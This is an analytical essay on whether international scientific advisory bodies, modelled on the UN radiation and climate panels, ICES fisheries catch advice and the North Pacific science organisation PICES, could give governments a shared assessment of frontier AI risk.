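# International scientific advisory bodies as a source of shared risk assessment for frontier AI

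## What advisory science bodies do, and why AI risk might need one

An international scientific advisory body assesses evidence for several governments but cannot bind any of them. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises on North Atlantic fish stocks, dates from 1902. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) traces the United Nations' bodies of this kind from a committee on atomic radiation, which the General Assembly set up in 1955, to the climate panel of 1988 and the biodiversity panel of 2012. Two such groups now work on artificial intelligence: the experts who write the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. It is an open question whether they can give states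 and AI companies a common account of the risks, and much of the evidence comes from the older bodies.

An advisory body on AI risk would have to work on the disagreement seen at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the council that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said that people could lose control of the future to AI. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said both were right (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or build new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety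 rules*, 2026).

On that day, two of the leading developers, the companies that train these systems, sounded more alarmed than the government of the country they work in, so the split is not neatly between governments and developers. But their alarm is hard to use as evidence. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) reports that former government evaluators and other experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. A warning from an interested party may still be true, but a minister who hears it has no independent way to tell.

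Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, where "general-purpose" means that one system can do many kinds of task. Few organisations build them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and China 24.2%. This count includes models that qualified through citations or number of users, so it is only a rough guide to the frontier. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, which suggests that the frontier is even more concentrated. The builders also hold most of the evidence about these systems, from training data to logs of how people use them, as *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes for court cases.

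Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early means acting on weak evidence and perhaps entrenching rules that do not work, while waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late. An advisory body cannot remove this dilemma, but it can tell every government at the same time how strong the current evidence is, which is more than each gets from its own advisers and from company announcements.

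A scientific advisory body produces an assessment, a structured judgement by a group of experts on what the existing evidence shows and how certain it is. Assessors mostly weigh what other people have measured and released, and sceptics of an AI panel focus most on this dependence. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review that sorts proposals for new AI bodies into seven types, collects their objections. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect research on digital technologies to be harder than research on climate or ecosystems because access to the data is often restricted. Roberts points out that almost two decades of multilateral assessments came before the climate panel, and that scientists agree much less about some AI risks. According to the review, a panel without decisive evidence might set AI researchers against each other in public. That would be a poor result, but perhaps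 still a useful one if the panel recorded exactly where they disagree and which measurement would settle it, since ministers hear the disagreement anyway in a less orderly form.

### Assessing, deciding and checking

Advisory bodies assess evidence, a job people often confuse with two others: deciding what to do and checking compliance with rules. In a house sale, different people do these three jobs. A surveyor estimates that the roof has five years left. The buyer decides whether to go ahead, based on what she can afford and how much risk she can live with. If she has the roof replaced, a building inspector checks the work against the code. The surveyor cannot stop the sale and is not expected to inspect the new roof.

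Radiation is the clearest example of this separation between states. The UN's committee on atomic radiation evaluates only sources, exposures and effects. Other organisations, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use its findings to shape safety standards. The climate panel follows a similar principle, with the motto "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". Its experts describe evidence and options without recommending a policy. Fisheries scientists go a little further and give managers a catch figure, but the managers can set a different one.

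Velasco and colleagues argue that separating assessment from regulation consistently makes a body more credible, because it shields the experts from political pressure. They support this with short histories of the UN bodies but do not compare them with bodies that do both jobs, so their evidence is too weak to justify "consistently". They acknowledge that separation also has drawbacks. The radiation committee depends on others to act on its findings, and its mandate excludes economic effects, the benefits of the technology and policy options, which are often what ministers most want to know about.

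The same split ran through the dispute at the Security Council. Part of it was about facts, such as how likely a loss of control is, but much of it was about what to do. Kratsios told the council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and opposed a global regulatory scheme, as The Indian Express reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. His objection does not in itself rule out a body that only assesses risk, and his premise is close to an argument for one, though Washington may not see it that way. No assessment would settle how much risk a country should accept in return for the benefits.

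### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash, Clark and colleagues give a well-known account of why decision-makers use some scientific assessments and shelve others. They argue that efforts to bring science into decisions are more likely to work when they raise the credibility, legitimacy and salience (relevance to a decision) of the information all at once. The definitions come from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), a working paper by much the same group.

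People find information credible when they think it is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Most decision-makers cannot judge this themselves, so they consider who took part, whether science or particular interests seemed to drive the process, and whether the organisation has been right before. Opponents of a finding know this and play up whatever uncertainty they can find. Credibility can also grow over time, as users compare old predictions with what happened.

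Legitimacy is about fairness. People judge it by who took part, who chose the questions, and whether anyone considered their concerns. In the climate panel's early years, participants from developing countries objected that it had too few scientists and perspectives from those countries, an objection that did not depend on the physics being wrong.

An assessment can be sound and fair and still fail to address the decision its readers face. The Global Biodiversity Assessment is the standard example. The parties to the biodiversity convention, its main intended audience, had little interest in the questions the assessors had chosen and largely ignored it. Even a good report is irrelevant if it arrives after the vote.

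All three depend on the audience's judgement, so one government may accept a document that another rejects. An international assessment of farming, conducted by more than 400 experts from 2005 to 2008, favoured agroecology, which applies ecological principles to farming, over industrial agriculture. Several governments rejected it, including those of the United States, Canada and Australia. Velasco and colleagues attribute this to economic interests and entrenched policy positions. By favouring one style of farming, the assessment had also arguably moved some way from assessing evidence towards deciding policy, which gave governments with large farm exports a reason to object.

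The difficulty for anyone designing a panel is that a gain in one quality often costs another. Cash and colleagues work through the combinations:

| To gain | A body might | And may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | let officials help choose the questions | credibility, if the science then looks political |
| Credibility | keep officials, sceptics and outsiders away from the experts | relevance, because nobody asks what users need; legitimacy, because fewer people have a say |
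| Legitimacy | widen the membership and the range of concerns | relevance to the original users; credibility, if the wider process looks political |

The losses can sometimes be avoided. Including scientists from countries that had no part in an assessment may add data that it lacked, raise questions that more governments care about and give those governments a stake in the result. Involving different groups at different stages also helps. The organisers of a US national climate assessment first had regional groups help set the agenda, for relevance and legitimacy, and then gave the analysis to a narrower set of experts.

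An AI panel faces an awkward choice about whether to include developers. Including them would bring in people who know the systems, and perhaps some of the data, but their employers stand to gain or lose from the findings. Velasco and colleagues think earlier panels, which dealt mainly with academic or public science, never fully confronted this problem.

The framework is based on a wide range of cases. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, which applies it to eruption warnings, the 2003 article drew on more than 30 case studies. But the working paper's four topics are groundwater on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasts, crop breeding and Atlantic fisheries, and none of them involves a technology that companies keep secret and governments see as a strategic asset. The framework's central claim is also imprecise. An assessment has to be good enough on each quality, but Cash and colleagues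 say only that such thresholds exist, that they vary by issue and over time, and that no formula for the balance is known. After a panel has failed, somebody can nearly always find a quality that it lacked. The framework is therefore more useful as a checklist than for predicting whether a panel will succeed.

### Measuring what happens to a finding

Take-up is what decision-makers do with a finding. The scale for take-up has four steps and applies to company managers and ministers alike.

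| Step | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Received | Decision-makers have the finding in hand | A briefing, minutes that note the report |
| Cited | They use it to argue or explain | A speech, the preamble to a decision, a company policy paper |
| Written into a rule | They turn it into a law, quota, standard or binding internal policy | The text of the rule |
| Complied with | The people under the rule do what it requires | Inspection results, landing records, test logs |

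The more usual words, "ignored" and "followed", leave out too much about how people respond to a finding. Suppose an advisory body reports to three governments that a certain class of AI model can break into hospital networks without human help. In the first country, the minister quotes the finding in a speech and does nothing else. The second passes a law requiring developers to test for this ability before release but does not check that they do, and half of them skip the test. The third government files the report, but the country's only developer reads it and voluntarily holds back a model. Either word could describe the second country, where parliament acted on the finding but half the developers did not. In the third, the government only received the report, yet behaviour changed more than in the other two countries.

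The invented case also shows some limits of the steps. They need not come in order, and one country can be on different steps at once, so governments and developers need separate entries. The steps also don't distinguish refusal from neglect. Governments that rejected the farming assessment count as having received it, just as governments that never opened the biodiversity assessment count as having received that one. Reaching a high step doesn't prove that the assessment caused anything. A developer may run a test because a report recorded a danger or because a recent accident frightened its board. A finding can also be wrong even when it leads to compliance.

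An advisory body has less control over a finding at each step of the scale. It can deliver a report and write it so that people want to quote it. Decision-makers control the third step, and nobody will know whether the fourth has happened unless someone checks.

### Why fisheries

Fisheries scientists have dealt with a problem similar to AI risk for more than a century. States that compete for the same fish share the risk that together they will take too many. Scientists can't count the fish, so they estimate the stock from samples, catch records and models, with wide margins of error. Some of the data comes from the fishing industry, whose income depends on the result. Ministers may also set aside the scientists' advice. All these features have counterparts in frontier AI, where states compete, the damage could cross borders, tests measure danger poorly and developers hold much of the data.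 The comparison is imperfect, partly because catch limits are set in tonnes, while there is no agreed unit for the danger of an AI system.

Fisheries also show how advisory science can fall short. When coastal states extended their control to 200 miles offshore in the late 1970s and early 1980s, many people expected new models of fish stocks to make fishing sustainable. Two decades later, Cash and colleagues found little evidence that overfishing had diminished much in most of those waters. They describe managers, scientists and fishermen blaming one another for the failures. Scientists often dismiss fishermen's observations as anecdotal and self-serving, while fishermen see scientists as aloof. Before the cod collapsed off Newfoundland, the official assessments used catch rates from the offshore fleet but had no comparable way to include the falling catches that inshore fishermen reported.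 The choice of data affected the accuracy of the assessments as well as their fairness.

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea has worked on these problems longer than any of the other bodies. It had nineteen member governments when Cash and colleagues wrote, including the United States and Russia. Over its first hundred years, it made its decision-making bodies more democratic and set up meetings where fisheries managers and scientists review the research programme and the basis of the advice together.

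## The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea: yearly catch advice and how often ministers exceed it

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) has twenty member countries around the North Atlantic and the Baltic, including the United States, Canada, Norway and the United Kingdom. Each sends at most two delegates to the governing council. ICES has no guidelines on whom countries should choose, so a delegate may be a laboratory director, a professor or a ministry official.

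The EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland request advice from ICES. So do an international commission for Atlantic salmon and the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), whose members agree rules for fishing in international waters. In 2023 ICES published 198 pieces of advice on how much fish to take, according to *How scientific advice is developed by ICES for EU Fisheries Policy decisions*, a presentation by Lordan, the chair of its Advisory Committee. Managers use this advice to set a total allowable catch (TAC), the tonnage they permit boats to take from a stock in a year.

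### From egg surveys to an advice sheet

The advice on north-east Atlantic mackerel for 2026 illustrates the process. Mackerel range from Portugal to Greenland, and scientists estimate the stock from indirect evidence. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) lists several kinds. Every three years, ships collect mackerel eggs, and scientists use them to estimate how many adults spawned. A summer survey in the Nordic seas gives an index of abundance for each age of fish. Scientists also release fish with electronic tags and count how many turn up in later catches.

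The council's scientists also use catch records, but cautiously. They give very little weight to figures from before 2000 because they suspect considerable underreporting. Some fleets also throw unwanted fish back, and only part of the fishery measures how much.

A statistical model then reconstructs the history of the stock that best fits all the evidence, tracking each year's young fish as they age and die. For 1998, the model estimates the spawning stock (the mature fish) at 3.2 million tonnes, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 3.7 million.

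An expert group runs the model each year, and a separate workshop occasionally re-examines the method. The 2025 workshop changed the assumption about how many mackerel die of natural causes. This raised both the estimate of the stock and the thresholds against which ICES judges it, so the higher estimate did not make the stock look safer.

Other scientists review the analysis, and a drafting group turns it into advice. The Advisory Committee, on which every member country has a representative, must then agree the text. Governments appoint these representatives, and openness is the safeguard against political influence at this last stage. ICES's *How we work* explains that the analysis and peer review are public and that observers from the authorities concerned can attend every step. Anyone can look up the mackerel assessment online, for example.

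On 30 September 2025, ICES advised that catches in 2026 should be no more than 174,357 tonnes. Scientists presented the advice to the coastal states in London on 16 October, and the decision was then up to governments. Within the EU, the European Commission consults regional groups of fishermen and environmentalists, negotiates with non-EU countries and drafts a proposal. Fisheries ministers then settle most TACs in private over three days. They divide each TAC between member states in proportions based on historical catches.

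### The rule that turns an estimate into tonnes

ICES gets from the stock estimate to the catch figure with a harvest control rule, a formula agreed in advance. The formula relies on reference points, which are agreed values of stock size or fishing pressure at which the advice changes. For mackerel in 2025 they were:

- a target fishing rate, F_MSY, of 0.191. Fishing at this rate should give the largest catch that the stock can sustain over time. In a year it would remove about 17 of every 100 fish aged four to eight, if nothing else killed them;
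- a trigger of 4,119,337 tonnes of spawning fish;
- a lower limit of 3,067,017 tonnes, the smallest spawning stock that has produced good numbers of young in the past.

The trigger is 34% above the lower limit to allow for error in the stock estimate. When the estimated stock equals the trigger, there should be about a 5% chance that the true stock is below the limit.

If the spawning stock is above the trigger, ICES advises fishing at F_MSY. Between the trigger and the lower limit, it reduces the rate in proportion:

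fishing rate = F_MSY × (spawning stock ÷ trigger)

When a stock is below the lower limit, ICES cuts the rate further, until the forecast gives at least a 50% chance that the stock will be back above the limit the year after. If stopping all fishing would not achieve this, ICES normally advises no catch.

The scientists forecast a spawning stock of 2,740,823 tonnes for 2025. Dividing this by the trigger gives 0.665, and multiplying by 0.191 gives a fishing rate of 0.127, which corresponds to a catch of 299,010 tonnes in the forecast. They would have advised that catch if the formula had no lower limit for the stock. Because the stock was below that limit, the rate had to come down to 0.072 and the catch to 174,357 tonnes. With a stock of 3.5 million tonnes, between the two thresholds, the rate would have been 0.162.

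The advice sheet sets out these options and several others:

| Option for 2026 | Fishing rate | Catch in tonnes | Chance that the stock is below the lower limit in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fishing | 0 | 0 | 39% |
| ICES advice | 0.072 | 174,357 | 50% |
| Proportional reduction only | 0.127 | 299,010 | 57% |
| Full target rate | 0.191 | 435,390 | 65% |
| Same catch as in 2025 | 0.36 | 755,143 | 79% |

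The last column is less certain than it appears, because fish aged two and three make up more than 40% of the spawning stock forecast for 2027, and the scientists had to assume how many of them there would be. ICES warns that the advice is sensitive to this assumption. The rule still has a practical advantage, because people can argue about the formula before they know whose catch it will cut. A later section considers whether anything similar could work for AI.

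### How often ministers exceed the advice

The most detailed study of how closely ministers follow ICES advice covers the EU from 2001 to 2015. In *Landing the blame*, Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues (2016) collected about 3,000 decisions on total allowable catches (TACs) for 47 species and could compare roughly half of them with the advice. They added up the tonnes by which TACs exceeded the advice and divided the sum by the total tonnage ICES had advised. They counted a TAC below the advice as zero excess, so a low TAC for one stock did not offset a high TAC for another.

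On average, ministers set catch limits 471,490 tonnes a year, or 20%, above the advice. The excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, but the share of limits set above the advice stayed at about 70%.

Both can be true. Suppose scientists advise 1,000 tonnes for each of ten stocks. In the first year ministers set seven of the TACs at 1,500 tonnes, and some years later they set the same seven at 1,100. The number of TACs above the advice hasn't changed, but the excess has fallen from 35% of the total advised tonnage to 7%. People can therefore reach opposite conclusions about how closely ministers now follow the advice, depending on whether they count TACs or tonnes.

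Measuring the excess in tonnes gives the largest stocks the most weight. Blue whiting, horse mackerel, mackerel, sprat, herring and cod made up about 80% of the EU's excess, so ministers could set the limit for a small, depleted stock above the advice every year without much effect on the total. Counting the TACs set above advice gives every stock equal weight, but treats an excess of 1% the same as one of 100%.

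Carpenter extended the count to 2019 in *Uncovering the EU member states most responsible for setting fishing quotas*, written for the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank. Over the whole period, ministers set six in ten TACs above the advice. The excess fell from 39% to 10%, and the share of TACs above advice fell from eight in ten to five in ten. The foundation was campaigning for ministers to follow the advice, though it used public figures that others can check. Its starting figure of 39% is also higher than the 33% that Carpenter and colleagues had found for 2001. The direction of the trend is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

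Total allowable catches (TACs) often cover different areas from those where the stocks live, so someone must decide how to divide the catch advice among TACs. Carpenter and colleagues formally asked the European Commission how it does this but received no explanation. Where one stock fell under several TACs, they assumed the advice was divided equally among them.

The newest count for the UK is the government's own *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK* (2024), which found that 36 of 79 TACs for 2024 (46%) were in line with ICES advice. Two of the 79 could not be scored. The figure was 32 for 2023 and 26 or 27 in each of the three years before. The British test is harder to pass than the EU one, so these figures don't show that the UK did slightly worse than the EU in 2019. Under the British test, a TAC at or below the advice can still fail if countries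 have no agreement on sharing the stock, or if total catches exceeded the advice in at least two of the last three years and nobody has done anything about it.

In their most recent decisions, made in the autumn of 2026, EU ministers set Baltic TACs for 2027. According to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict*, the TAC for sprat follows the scientific advice and the one for central Baltic herring is below it. Both are large increases, of 44% and 71%, which made the advice easy to follow.

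### Why the excess fell

The EU's 2013 reform of its Common Fisheries Policy may explain some of the fall in the excess, but not any part that came before it. The reform committed the EU to fishing at sustainable rates by 2015 where possible and by 2020 at the latest. A legal deadline gives ministers a reason to cite when fishermen at home want to catch more. But the excess was already down to 7% in the TACs for 2015, only the second set after the reform. An average for 2001 to 2015 and figures for the two end years don't show how much of the fall came before the reform.

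The law is also weaker than the deadline suggests. For 2020, ICES advised no catch of several stocks, including cod, but ministers set TACs above zero. Friends of the Irish Environment, a campaign group, challenged those TACs, and the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the TACs in January 2024 in case C-330/22. Boats fishing for other species also catch these fish, and a TAC of zero might have forced them to stop fishing. The judges accepted that ministers could allow for this. The ruling leaves the deadline in place for stocks that boats target directly, but it shows that ministers with a legal duty to fish sustainably can still, in some cases, set catch limits above the scientists' advice.

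Public advice sheets may also have helped, because nobody outside government could have counted the excess without them. Ministers who expect to be ranked publicly on how far they exceed the advice have a reason to follow it more closely. The New Economics Foundation published its comparison for six years. In Britain, the number of TACs that passed the government's test rose from 27 to 36 in the two years after the first official report. Auditing may have contributed to this rise, but stocks and advice changed in the same years, and nobody has compared Britain with a similar country that published no audit.

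Changes in the advice itself may explain much of the decline in the excess. When a stock recovers, scientists advise larger catches, which ministers can easily accept. Carpenter and colleagues found that the member states for which ICES advised the deepest cuts tended to have the largest excess, a relationship that accounted for 56% of the differences between states. They also cite Biais, who found that between 1984 and 1992 ministers followed the advice well only when scientists proposed small changes. If fewer stocks needed deep cuts after 2001, the excess would have shrunk even without ministers becoming more willing to follow the advice.

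The studies do not separate these explanations. They support only the conclusion that EU ministers moved closer to the advice over two decades in which legal pressure, publicity and the state of some stocks all changed. A much harder test is a stock that needs a deep cut and is shared by several governments. In Carpenter and colleagues' data, TACs in which countries outside the EU held a large share exceeded the advice by 24% on average, somewhat more than other TACs did.

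### Mackerel

Mackerel used to concern mainly the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands. Then the fish spread into new waters. Icelandic boats caught 363 tonnes in 2005 and 112,286 tonnes in 2008, and Greenland's catch rose from 62 tonnes in 2011 to 78,581 in 2014. Iceland and Greenland wanted shares that the older fishing nations did not want to give up. The parties have not all agreed on a set of quotas since 2010. Each declares its own, and the total has exceeded the advised catch every year.

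| Year | ICES advice (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770,358 | 864,000 | 838,441 | 9% |
| 2020 | 922,064 | 1,090,879 | 1,031,828 | 12% |
| 2021 | 852,284 | 1,199,103 | 1,082,656 | 27% |
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | 1,046,702 | 32% |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,188,265 | 1,056,526 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 | 21% |
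| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (estimate) | 31% |

The governments exceeded the advice despite accepting the science behind it. In October 2024 delegations from all six coastal parties (the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland) met in London and accepted the ICES figure of 576,958 tonnes for 2025, as the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks* records. The declared quotas then came to 132% of that figure. Russia also fishes for mackerel and was not part of the agreement, but the excess was more than twice Russia's 2024 catch. On the scale of take-up, the advice reached the third step as a joint figure, but the national quotas reversed that before fishing began.

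This happens because a government that cuts its own quota bears the whole loss but shares the extra fish with its rivals. It may also expect that low catches now will weaken its claim when the states finally agree on shares. Better stock estimates would not change either calculation, though scientists do report where the fish are, and some governments want to base the shares on that.

In September 2025 ICES cut its catch advice by 70%. Three months later the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands made a deal without the EU and Greenland. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) shows that they took note of the ICES advice and set a total allowable catch of 299,010 tonnes, 71% above it. WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* reports that the Faroese government described the figure as being in accordance with ICES's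 F_MSY principle. This is partly right, because the figure comes from the ICES advice sheet, which calculates it with the proportional formula. But that formula on its own applies only to a stock above the lower limit, and this one was below it. ICES's table of options lets ministers see what each catch would do to the stock, but they can also cite the table to support rejecting the advice.

The four parties gave themselves 79.45% of their total allowable catch (TAC), or about 237,600 tonnes. That share alone was 36% more than ICES had advised for all countries combined. The European Commission warned of irreversible damage to the stock. The EU industry group Europêche complained in *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU, rewards overfishing and creates unlevel playing field* that only the EU was following the main advice. Russia declared a quota of 67,548 tonnes, which brought the five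 states' combined quotas above the four-party TAC before counting the EU or Greenland.

In June 2026 the other members of NEAFC voted to limit Russia's mackerel catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes. They also forbade their own ships to refuel Russian vessels that exceeded this limit or take fish from them, and the EU, the UK and Iceland decided to close their ports to such vessels. The measures were due to start on 28 August despite Russia's objection, according to the European Commission statement in Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). The Commission blames years of overfishing "particularly by the Russian Federation", but ICES's catch figures only partly support this. Russian boats took 84,526 tonnes in 2024, about 9% of the total, and without them the catch would still have exceeded the advice by about 74,000 tonnes.

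On 30 September 2026, ICES advised a mackerel catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reported that the spawning stock was back above the precautionary limit, which would mean that the harshest part of the rule no longer applied. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) reported that British fishermen and processors welcomed the increase and asked for a wider international agreement. *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026), however, reported a cut of 11%.

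Both can be correct, because ICES compares its advice with the previous advice and with the expected catch. The advice was 102% higher than the year before. If the 11% refers to the expected catch, as seems likely, boats were on course to take about 397,000 tonnes in 2026, more than double what ICES had advised.

The six coastal parties met in London on 20–22 October 2026 and agreed a TAC in line with the new advice, but again did not agree on how to share it, according to the Russian trade outlet Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*. NEAFC then adopted the same total by majority vote, with Russia voting against. It set aside 1,765 tonnes for Russia, half of one per cent of the total, with penalties for exceeding that amount (Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*). Under a separate arrangement with the Faroe Islands, Russian boats get 4,959 tonnes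 of mackerel in an exchange that lets Faroese boats catch cod and haddock in Russian waters (Local.fo's *Faroese Barents Sea catch quotas to rise in 2027*).

The position at the end of 2026 resembles the one two years earlier, when the same six parties also accepted the scientists' figure, but four of them now have a sharing deal that runs through 2028. Their 79.45% share of the new TAC would be about 280,400 tonnes, leaving 72,500 tonnes for everyone else. Whether total catches stay within the TAC depends mostly on whether the EU accepts a share of what remains.

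Customers have pressed for an agreement too. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable seafood, estimates that the combined catch of mackerel, blue whiting and herring exceeded the advice by about 7.5 million tonnes over the last ten years. All the fisheries for these stocks in the north-east Atlantic have lost its certificate, and a group of 58 companies has called for a deal on catch shares, as Fishnews' *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди* reports. This outside audit has financial consequences, but they have not been enough to produce a deal.

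The mackerel dispute is both encouraging and discouraging for a body that advises on AI risk. Governments that quarrel bitterly over fish have kept accepting one scientific estimate of how much mackerel can be caught in total, and AI panels hope to provide roughly this kind of shared assessment. But the governments still did not restrain their fishing, because they disagreed about who should catch less.

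### Whether the advice is itself too high

All these figures are based on the assumption that the advice is correct, but some fisheries scientists think it often allows too much fishing. Rainer Froese and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025, using the western Baltic as their example, that official assessments had repeatedly overestimated stocks and predicted recoveries that never came. If they are right, ministers who followed the advice exactly would still have allowed overfishing, and a fall in the excess over advice is weaker evidence of healthier stocks than it seems.

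Critics can point to the mackerel advice. ICES advised a catch of 576,958 tonnes for 2025, and by the end of that September it judged the stock to be below the lower limit. Under its advice for 2026, there was an even chance that the stock would still be below that limit a year later. A more cautious adviser could have recommended no fishing, which would have reduced the risk to 39%.

ICES holds that its rule for setting catch advice already includes caution. For mackerel, the rule caps the target fishing rate at the level that gives the stock a 95% chance of staying above its lower limit in the long run. Once a stock has fallen below the limit, it may be impossible to meet that standard. Even a zero catch of mackerel in 2026 could not have reduced the risk of being below the limit to 5%. ICES expected its advice to lead to recovery above the limit in the short term and warned that larger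 catches would make this less likely. On the badly depleted stocks of the Celtic and Irish Seas, Lordan has said that fishing is probably not the only cause but is the only one that people can control (WeAreAquaculture's *ICES issues 2026 fishing advice for key European regions*).

The mackerel record cannot settle which of these views is right. Catches have averaged 39% above the advice since 2010, so the decline may be due to advice that was too high, to governments that exceeded it, or to both along with poor years for young fish. Nobody has seen what would happen if boats caught only what ICES advised. The four parties to the 2025 deal seem to expect that catches may continue to exceed the advice for some time. They asked ICES to test a new long-term rule for the stock, including scenarios in which catches are 10, 20 and 30% above the advice every year.

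## The North Pacific Marine Science Organization: rival powers doing science together without setting limits

Canada, China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States run the North Pacific Marine Science Organization, known as PICES (short for "Pacific ICES"). It does not tell anyone how much fish to catch. Several of its members are military rivals, including China and the United States, the two countries that any assessment of frontier AI most needs to involve.

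Scientists in the region began to want such a body in the late 1970s. *PICES at 32*, an outside review of the organisation (Hofmann, Checkley and colleagues, 2024), reports that they hoped for a forum to share data, plan research and give advice on fisheries, much as ICES did in the Atlantic. The founding convention came into force in 1992 with Canada, Japan and the United States as the first parties, and the other three joined later. The agreed mandate covers research and data exchange. The convention also lets the governing council consider requests for scientific advice, but PICES has no duty to produce any regularly.

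### How PICES works

Delegates from the six governments sit on the governing council, which approves the budget, the expert groups and the publications. Under it, a science board oversees two technical committees, on monitoring and data, and five scientific committees, on fisheries, biology, pollution, physics and climate, and the human side of the ocean. Temporary expert groups do most of the work. A group might spend three years on ocean acidification and then write a report. A small secretariat in British Columbia supports this work and organises an annual meeting.

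Some of the most useful results concern methods. In 2000, 29 scientists from all the member countries met in Nemuro, Japan, to design a common computer model of plankton, which researchers later extended to herring and saury. Another group compared the six countries' measurements of carbon dioxide in seawater, which are of little use together if each laboratory measures differently. Its successor helped set up a shared database and produced a manual for taking the measurements.

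PICES also publishes a status report on the ecosystems of the whole North Pacific, covering topics from climate and plankton to seabirds and people. This report is the closest PICES comes to a regular assessment.

The North Pacific Marine Science Organization does not give routine catch advice, set total allowable catches or manage fisheries. The separate North Pacific Fisheries Commission (NPFC) manages fish stocks in the international waters of the North Pacific. In 2024 the commission adopted an interim harvest control rule for Pacific saury, which its own working group had proposed. NPFC (2025) lists the rule among the responses to a performance review.

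PICES sometimes answers questions from governments. The United States asked what regime shifts (abrupt changes in an ecosystem) mean for fisheries, and PICES published a report in 2005. A Canadian inquiry into the decline of sockeye salmon in the Fraser River paid PICES $120,000 to investigate conditions at sea. The deputy director of PICES led the work and testified. His team proposed the marine gauntlet hypothesis, which holds that young salmon have to survive a series of marine conditions as they head out to sea.

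Although PICES has no power over anyone's catch, governments can also stop it from publishing a report. In December 2024 its council voted by correspondence not to publish the final report of a working group on using the ocean to remove carbon from the air, according to PICES's *2024 December Intersessional Governing Council Meeting Report and Decisions* (2024). The council published no reason for rejecting the report. It also turned down a proposed successor group, whose aims it had earlier called too ambitious.

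### What the reviewers found

The council commissioned the review, and the five reviewers reported in July 2024. They included Fangli Qiao, who represented China on the council, and Sinjae Yoo, who had chaired the science board. Their evidence came mostly from interviews with PICES participants, along with written answers from the governments. The review is therefore a good guide to what insiders think of the organisation but weak evidence of its effects on policy.

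Hofmann and colleagues praise PICES as a trusted meeting place and credit it with important research. They also argue that its response to the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 shows it can give governments timely advice. Within a month of the accident, Qiao and colleagues had published a forecast of how the radioactive material would drift over the following decades, and later measurements agreed with it. But that was the speed of one research team, and PICES did not set up its working group on radiation until August 2013, more than two years after the accident.

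The criticisms are more specific than the praise. Status reports were meant to come out about every five years, but the third appeared in 2021, eleven years after the second, and its data stopped in 2016. Authors were hard to recruit, and collecting the data took a long time. FUTURE, the main research programme since 2009, had produced "few tangible products", most of which did not answer questions the governments were asking. The reviewers thought continuing it would be a poor use of limited resources.

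Contact with policymakers was mostly ad hoc. The governments did not fully know what PICES could offer, and PICES did not fully know what they needed. In Cash and colleagues' framework, PICES was credible and legitimate but not relevant enough. The secretariat had too few people to take on new work, and governments were often slow to name expert group members and did not explain the delays.

Hofmann and colleagues mainly recommended that PICES supply "actionable" information, mostly forecasts and up-to-date reports that governments could use in decisions. They did not propose catch advice or any power to set limits. By May 2026 the response was still at an early stage, as PICES's *2026 May Intersessional Governing Council Meeting Report and Decisions* (2026) and the council's earlier reports show.

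| Recommendation | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Change the organisation's role | The council had adopted a new mission statement in November 2025 |
| Write a new strategic plan | A working group existed on paper, but governments had not finished naming its members |
| End FUTURE and design a successor | FUTURE was winding down; the successor was still to come |
| Make status reports faster | The council had put back the start of the group for the fourth report from late 2026 to 2027 |
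| Speed up appointments to expert groups | The council had a preferred method, for possible adoption in September |
| Shorten the annual meeting | The 2026 meeting was to be slightly shorter |
| Find more money and staff | PICES was on an austerity budget |

In November 2024 the council told its executive secretary to draft a letter asking governments what science they needed (PICES, 2024). Council members received the template more than a year later, in December 2025. No delegate spoke against the new goal in the opening speeches of November 2025, so the delay more likely reflects a small staff and the council's need to win the support of six ministries at each step.

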